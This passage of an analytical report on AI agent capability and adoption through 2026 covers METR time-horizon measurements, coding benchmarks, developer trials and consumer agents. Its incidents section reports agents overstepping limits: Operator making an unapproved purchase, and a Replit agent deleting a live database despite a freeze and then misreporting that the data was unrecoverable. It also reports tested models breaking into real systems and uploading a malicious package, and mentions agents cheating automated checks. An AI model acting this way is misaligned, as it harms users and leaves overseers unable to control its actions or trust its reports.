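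Four months later, in February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had asked an agent to set up a system for analysing video from his home cameras. The agent worked for about half an hour, looking up solutions to several problems and fixing them without his help. He thought the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He added that agents still needed direction and oversight, and that they worked best on well-specified tasks with results that can be tested. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because the decade was for an agent that could do an employee's whole job and the December change was in programming. Some of the change he reported may also come from his using agents more. In October he said that he had written his latest project almost entirely by hand, with autocomplete, and that he had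 tried agents only a few times and found them unhelpful.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best evidence for a steady rate of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

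METR first has people do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people for speed and stopped attempts after eight hours. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

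Each agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the automatic check by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*k*)

*T* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80% for the best public models of February and March 2026. Those two points make *k* about 0.67. The same curve then puts the 90% horizon at 27 minutes and the 99% horizon at 44 seconds.

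The last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons.

The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR staff member who says that people read too much into the graph. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares them to the work of a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee can do much more in 12 hours.

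### The trend and its critics

In its original paper, METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the faster rate by almost 7.

Unlike most forecasters in this record, some people who followed this trend were too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a prediction she made that January, before the next model's results were public. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months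 after the previous record holder. She concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and for many of the long ones METR had only guessed how long a human would take. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

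The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, so it is better established than the horizons themselves, which could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

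Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the paper finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look more impressive than it was, but does not weaken the recent part, which covers the longer, harder tasks.

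A more serious objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation based on other test scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's.

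Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation, since the highest 80% figure METR had given for public models that spring was about 1.5 hours, seven or eight times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length, but the 50% level is less sensitive to this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of under four hours. That is still several times shorter than METR's, so most of Naam's point holds.

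The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varies widely by type of work, which a single time horizon does not show. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

METR has responded to its critics by changing the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical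 arguments. Both tasks are hard to check automatically, whereas developers have made their largest recent gains in coding and mathematics by training models on problems that a computer can check.

### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the job, the agent has a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it catches and fixes half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong, and the chance rises to 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰). If it fixes nine mistakes out of ten, the chance is about 90%. A small improvement in catching mistakes can therefore make long tasks possible quite suddenly, which may be part of what Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

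The 37% figure is calculated as if mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step. If that were true, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours and compares this assumption with the curve through METR's two estimates.

| Success rate | Horizon on the fitted curve | Horizon if errors strike at a constant rate |
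|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |

Real agents are less reliable on short tasks than the constant rate implies, probably because they tend to fail on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one task in 64.

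If an agent always fails at a task, running it again doesn't help. But a user who learns which tasks the agent always gets right can rely on it for those, even if its average score is poor. It is hard to tell in advance which tasks an agent will always get right and which it will always fail.

An agent also has to find out about a mistake before it can correct it. It learns of a bug when a program crashes or fails a test, but a badly chosen research question produces no error message, so the agent keeps building on it. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for tasks with frequent checks and may be too optimistic for tasks without them, where one early misunderstanding makes later steps wrong as well. Even work that passes a check may not be a real success. Metavert quotes METR's finding that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the supposed successes on tasks longer than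 eight hours.

These problems have led some researchers to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. In February 2026 a Princeton group including the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed twelve measures of reliability. They cover whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it still works when its instructions or surroundings change slightly, whether it can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its failures do. The group tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly while capability had risen quickly. This agrees with Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars, where each additional nine of reliability took about as much work as the one before. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, though, so the tests need to be repeated on them.

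### Would a maintainer merge it?

Most coding tests run a program's automatic checks on the agent's change. In real projects, a maintainer responsible for the code also reads the change and decides whether to add it to the project. METR (2026) measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test built from real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic checks, even after METR allowed for how strict the maintainers were.

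METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% acceptance as matching human work. On this adjusted scale, the AI models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic checks. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt, while a human programmer normally receives comments and tries again.

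Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a test around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, from June 2026. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, along with the criteria for judging solutions, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer reject the change outright. Other solutions are scored on the weighted criteria they meet.

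One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line of longer warnings with the new function and the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical on screen, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each longer warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to block the change, and ordinary automated tests would have missed it.

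Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test harder in October. Compared with version 1.1, tasks have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 67% more files on average. The tasks also test thoroughness, for example by expecting an agent that is told about a bug in one place to find and fix the same bug in similar code. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Cognition called agentic software engineering "far from solved". In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

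Solutions that fail a blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of solutions cleared every blocker, and probably more. It does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. Cognition has a commercial interest in the test because it makes a competing model, SWE-2. That model fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, while Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 49.1%, so the company did not design the new version to favor its own model.

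Cognition replaced the older version partly because coding tests wear out. Once most models score highly, the test no longer separates them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for the same models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on jobs they do by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
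| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

On the older version, SWE-2 came first and all five agents appeared to have nearly solved the test. On the newer version, SWE-2 scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. A clear-path argument based on the older scores would have implied that only a few percentage points remained. But the newer version is harder by design, so a low score on it is not evidence that agents have got worse or that progress has stopped. Test designers keep choosing tasks that current models fail, so the latest test is a poor guide to how well agents do ordinary work.

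### Trials with working developers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to find out whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

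The result applies to a narrow case. The developers had worked on their code for years, so they had little to learn from AI, and few had much practice with the particular tool. The best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and METR says the later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) cites its results from a February progress report. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

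The second trial also probably understates the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for their absence. METR decided to change the design. The developers' reluctance is some evidence for the premise that people will keep using the technology, and it makes randomised comparisons harder to run as agents get better.

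Controlled trials are still worth running because people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. In the first trial, developers who had just finished their tasks thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them rely on the same kind of judgment.

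## AI agents in everyday use

By December 2026 many programmers were using AI agents for much of their working week, and millions of people had tried one for shopping or email. Companies outside the software industry had adopted agents more slowly and kept people closely involved in the work. The evidence comes from surveys, app statistics and the records of companies that sell agents, because controlled tests could not have shown how widely agents were used. Those companies choose which records to publish.

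The term "agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. That definition covers both a program that looks up one order number and one that works alone for hours. Because definitions vary, a company can report more agents by relabelling its chatbots, and two surveys of "agent use" may be counting different things.

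### Coding

Programmers adopted agents first and use them most. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about 31% of respondents used agents at work and 14% used them every day. A research team led by Romain Robbes searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for traces left by coding agents, such as settings files, and estimated that 16–23% of the projects had used an agent by autumn 2025. In a 2026 report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic said the share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If its starting share was similar to the team's estimate, agents have now been active in at least a third of projects. The project figures count a project where someone tried an agent once the same as one where agents write everything, so they are better evidence of how widely agents have spread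 than of how much people rely on them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is half a working week, and a much better sign of routine use than the number of installations. But a minority who run agents all day could account for much of the average, which presumably excludes people who stopped using the tool.

Even with heavy use, programmers usually leave the agent alone only briefly. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

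By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can switch this off for a whole session. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every step and learn to watch for trouble. Some of the difference may also arise because people who disliked handing over control probably stopped using Claude Code long before session 750.

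Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. Its best evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Few users are as skilled or motivated as Anthropic's employees, so other firms may not be able to match these results.

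Coding agents still count as deployed, though with a programmer nearby. The sample in Anthropic's later report alone covers about 235,000 people, most of whom had no part in building the agent and use it on their own projects.

### Customer service and office work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how people who build agents for companies run them. Between April and November 2025 the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey replies, concentrating on the 86 replies that described an agent in production (serving real users) or in a pilot. They call both kinds of agent "deployed", although six of the 20 teams interviewed were still running pilots.

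Of the 60 agents with available data, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs are much safer because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of finishing ten steps without a mistake.

Most teams also fix the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Sixteen of the 20 teams worked in a similar way, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a closed test environment with automatic checks.

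Human review is the most common way to check an AI agent's work. Of 31 systems, 74% relied on human reviewers, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules; many combined these methods. A programmer can run a test on new code within seconds, but few office jobs have such a quick check. The team behind an AI insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or someone loses money.

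Some teams avoid the problem by limiting what the agent can do. One company's agent investigates faults in its computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change anything. About half of the surveyed agents served their own companies' employees, who can spot a bad answer and do less damage with it than a customer would.

The margin of sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way for the 68%, which is based on 60 answers, and about 15 for the 74%, which is based on 31. The researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course and their own professional networks, so the teams probably know more about agents than most. The survey closed in October 2025, before the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed that December. A survey today might well find agents taking more steps on their own.

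Two companies have publicly reversed decisions about AI in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and was hiring customer service staff again. Klarna kept the assistant but dropped its plan to rely on it so heavily. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologised for cutting 45 call-centre jobs after it introduced a voice bot, and reversed the cuts.

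Figures for companies in general are less precise. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, but its question covers AI of any kind, including tools that only analyse text or images. In mid-2025 the consultancy McKinsey asked nearly 2,000 people about agents, and 23% said their organisations were expanding their use of them somewhere in the business. No more than 10% reported this for any single function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents are not a random sample of firms.

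Anthropic's records of how other companies use its models show a similar pattern. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or querying a database), nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls exaggerates coding's lead, because one programming job can involve hundreds of calls, while a customer's question about a refund may need two.

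Little is known about abandoned agent projects, and no study yet matches Gill's follow-up of expert systems. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This forecast can't be checked until 2028, though people often repeat it as if it were a count. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so their study doesn't show how many never got that far.

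Some office agents are deployed products, while others are still in pilots. An agent that a bank clerk uses every day to draft replies is deployed, but one whose builders must still review each answer is in a pilot, whatever the company calls it.

### Personal errands

Consumer agents spread much faster once large companies began to promote them. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails, book travel and buy things with the user's accounts. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive told investors that more than 10 million people had set up an agent, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

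Outside estimates broadly agree that Meta's Muse app reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days. According to Mendes (2026), in *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*, the research firm Sensor Tower has seen only 11 other apps do this since 2015. ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, and Claude's had 200,000. Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) adds that Meta can promote Muse inside apps with 3.6 billion daily users and spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude could not have matched that promotion, so the downloads are evidence of Meta's reach as well as of demand for agents.

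Continued use is better evidence than sign-ups that people will keep using a technology. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of American users were still using Muse seven days after installing it and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rival AI apps. About 2.5 million people used Muse on 16 October, which matches Zuckerberg's "one-quarter".

These are good figures for a new app, but they cover very little time, since nobody has had Muse for more than three months. Day-14 retention usually means the share of people who open the app on exactly that day, so it can miss someone who shops only on Saturdays. But heavy advertising brings in new people every day, and their first visits raise the daily total even if earlier users are leaving. Threads, Meta's previous big launch, lost most of its daily users within weeks in 2023, by outside estimates, but later recovered to more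 than 100 million a day.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, had a narrower launch in September, for people paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, which gives no user numbers. A third agent, Grok Bot from Musk's SpaceX, had 800,000 paying weekly users by early November, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Grok Bot is growing fast*.

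Running these agents is expensive. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, and Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, asked whether such costs would end personal agents. That same month Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said that offering Dots widely would take a breakthrough in efficiency, and predicted one. A month later OpenAI announced that it had made enough progress. In OpenAI's own test, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

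Fry's prediction was a small clear-path argument with one known obstacle, which the company says disappeared almost at once. It is unclear whether $20 covers the cost. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and Meta gives away the basic version of Muse, hoping to charge shops a fee on sales. People have used cheap or free agents for a few months, but they may be less willing to if prices rise to cover the computing.

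Muse meets the definition of deployment for online shopping, where about 2.5 million people a day used it in October. For most other errands, no published figures show how often people finish the job with an agent instead of taking over partway.

### What mistakes have cost

Known mistakes range from an unapproved purchase to a deleted database. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

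Stories like these cannot establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many purchases or database changes went well, and journalists have little reason to write about the ones that did. Anthropic's sample gives a rough idea of the stakes. Claude itself classified the tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but in a million calls that is still about 8,000 actions.

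Even a small error rate would also produce many mistakes at Muse's scale. If one daily user in ten bought something for $200 and the agent got 1% of those purchases wrong, shops would send out 2,500 wrong orders a day, worth about $500,000. Most buyers could return them, but somebody would have to pay for the returns and answer the complaints.

More serious cases came from security testing. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings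 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent will go wrong, because the testers had given the models a hacking task. But they do show a weakness in the usual safeguard. Companies limit the damage an agent can do by restricting its access, but in these tests someone had set up the restrictions wrongly, and the models did not stop on their own. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the agents in their survey handled confidential data, and the teams they interviewed prioritized correct answers over security.

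### Do organisations set the pace?

Use lags behind what agents can do in tests, and researchers disagree about why. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effect on society more than the speed of technical progress. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety. They think such delays can be shortened, and want researchers to work on making trials faster.

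Narayanan and Kapoor set out the historical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new machines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a program that hospitals bought to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The program performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

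People who expect fast adoption often point out that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. That was a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Opponents think the argument misses what is unusual about AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, the blogger argues, an organisation cannot hold it back for long, because AI could run the organisation too. Developers might reach that point by paying people to let them record a job, then training the next model on the recordings. That plan also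 faces organisational obstacles, since employers would have to allow the recording, and the recordings would seldom include unusual situations.

Kapoor and colleagues call this sort of view "technological determinism" and say that many heads of AI companies hold it and often ignore the bottlenecks. That is unfair to Amodei, whose essay they link to as an example. He lists human institutions and the slowness of physical experiments among the limits on progress, and argues that powerful AI would find ways around many of them over time.

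The 2025 and 2026 figures are consistent with both slow and fast change. Evidence for slow change includes the ten-step limit, the human reviewers, the few per cent of tool calls from any field outside coding, and the Klarna case. Evidence for fast change includes the 20 hours a week on Claude Code, the doubling of agent activity on GitHub within months, and the 10 million Muse agents in six weeks.

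Coding is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and colleagues' argument. The models improved in late 2025 and use rose within months, which suggests that adoption had been limited more by the models' capability than by management. They could answer that a programmer can start using an agent without anyone reorganizing a department. Anthropic's timing data also gives them some support, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly across several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps.

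The survey of agent builders, however, suggests that organisations are not the main obstacle. Asked for their main challenge, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. But engineers tend to see engineering problems, and the survey would have missed projects that cautious legal departments had already stopped. Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence that the agents themselves are a limit. They had leading agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

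On this evidence, the unreliability of agents and the slowness of organisations reinforce each other. A bank keeps a human reviewer because the agent makes mistakes, and the reviewer's time limits how much work the bank can give the agent. Even with a better model, the bank would keep the reviewer until it had measured the improvement, which takes months of ordinary use.

Muse grew without employers having to adopt it, but it still depends on other companies. For now it mostly has to use shops' websites as a person would. Meta is developing a standard with Shopify, Walmart and others that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent, but some retailers are wary of losing contact with their customers. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption among businesses to be "uneven" until agents have shown that they can operate safely.

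## Features that separated the paths, and how AI agents compare

Programmers have handed work to AI agents faster than most other office workers have. Adoption of the older technologies was also uneven. R1 reached routine use, but MYCIN, which used the same kind of rules, did not. Comparing the features of such cases may help explain why some kinds of agent work are spreading faster than others.

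### Eight cases and eight features

The table takes one claim from each path and records the conditions at the time someone made it. Each row is a statement that would favour arrival if true. A yes scores 1, a partly scores 0.5, and a no or an unknown scores 0.

| Feature | R1, 1979 | Falcon 9 booster, 2011 | Solar panels, 1975 | Dictation on PCs, 1997 | Driverless cars, 2015 | MYCIN, 1978 | Fusion, 1976 | Starship, 2017 |
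|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single error costs little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A partial product is useful while people check it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Trials are cheap and fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Someone has measured the remaining obstacles | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
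| Money and inputs are growing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing methods look sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Upkeep is light | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Buyers, regulators and infrastructure are ready | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Total** | 6.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
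| **Outcome** | On time | Routine use | Routine use, 25 years late on price | Routine use, about 20 years late | Late, as taxis in about 15 cities | Stalled | Stalled | Late |

A historian writing today would fill in two rows differently. Nobody in 1976 could know that the fusion budget would peak a year later, so fusion gets a yes for money. In 1997 the methods behind dictation looked good enough to the people using them, so dictation gets a yes for methods, although neural networks later replaced them.

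All four cases with a total of 6 or more reached routine use. Of the four with 3 or less, only the robotaxi has done so, and only in some cities. The totals are much less useful for predicting dates. Solar panels have the highest total and missed their price target by 25 years, while R1 scored lower and was on time. Fye and colleagues likewise found that experts predict events better than dates.

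### Cheap errors, partial products and fast trials

SpaceX could afford to crash boosters on flights that customers had already paid for, whereas a single accident led California to suspend Cruise's permits.

Dictation doesn't fit the rule well. A wrong word takes a few keystrokes to fix, yet dictation reached most new PCs two decades later than researchers expected. One reason may be that the time spent on corrections adds up. Suppose someone dictates a 300-word letter in two minutes, the program gets 10% of the words wrong, and each correction takes six seconds. Corrections add three minutes, so the letter takes five, the same as typing it at 60 words a minute. If the program gets 2% wrong, the letter takes a little over two and a half minutes.

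The average cost of observed errors can also mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the failures of AI agents as mostly benign, with a few that are catastrophic. If 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $1 and the other costs $100,000, the average is about $101. Someone who has watched a hundred failures will probably have seen only $1 failures, and would estimate the average at $1.

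A partial product helps because it brings in money and experience while the builders finish the job. DEC could use R1 while it still made mistakes because the person who used to configure the orders checked its output. A fusion reactor that gets 90% of the way to producing net electricity has no electricity to sell. Driver assistance is useful and sells well, but drivers watch the road less as its errors become rarer, so this partial product may never lead to a car that drives without supervision.

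Fast trials let builders learn from many failures. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a post by Karpathy listing three conditions for a neural network to practise a task. The system must be able to start again from the same point, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Speech researchers met all three once they had shared recordings with correct transcripts, while fusion researchers met none because each new machine took years to build.

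A cheap trial tests only the conditions it includes. MYCIN's test on old cases didn't measure whether a busy doctor would use it. Waymo had driven billions of simulated miles by 2020, but its cars still drove into freeway construction zones in 2026.

### Measured obstacles, money and new methods

SpaceX and its rivals could judge reuse by the number of flights a booster needed to break even, which United Launch Alliance had estimated. Nobody had a comparable count of the rare situations that drivers meet, and Musk's figure of 8 billion was a guess.

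Fusion shows why measurement isn't enough, because a good measure of one obstacle can make the whole list of obstacles look better understood than it is. Physicists knew the gain (Q) of each tokamak to a decimal place, but Q describes the plasma, and 17 of the 21 areas where ERDA's planners needed success were in engineering.

Money and inputs mattered most where they kept growing for decades, as they did for solar panels. The 1976 fusion plan lost its funding, but Cruise and ITER had plenty, so money does not guarantee deployment. It is also nearly useless as an early sign of success, since seven of the eight cases are marked yes for money and inputs. That is probably because people tend to make confident forecasts when money is coming in.

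The contrast between Starship and the Falcon 9 booster supports the idea that paths stall when they depend on an invention. Speech recognition fits this idea less well, because the field needed a new method and got one, although many of its researchers had expected the old techniques to last. So experts may be unable to tell beforehand whether their field needs a new method, and a field that does need one may still reach its goal.

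### Upkeep, buyers and permission

The best evidence that upkeep matters is Gill's study of expert systems, which found that most fell out of use within five years, partly because their builders had left. R1 needed constant upkeep but survived because it saved DEC far more than the upkeep cost. Survival probably depends on the cost of upkeep relative to the benefit. Solar panels needed little upkeep, so they could succeed with thin margins.

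R1 and MYCIN also differed in their buyers, since DEC badly wanted to solve a problem and most doctors did not think they had one. Fusion had willing buyers too, since any working plant could have sold power through the existing grid, but this did not bring a working plant closer. Regulators have so far delayed robotaxis more than they have stopped them. Even after this November's freeway ban in California, Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

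### Three kinds of agent work

The same statements can be marked for agents as of December 2026. Nobody knows these outcomes yet.

| Feature | Code with automatic tests | Office work that a person checks | Unsupervised action that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single error costs little | Partly | Partly | No |
| A partial product is useful while people check it | Yes | Yes | No |
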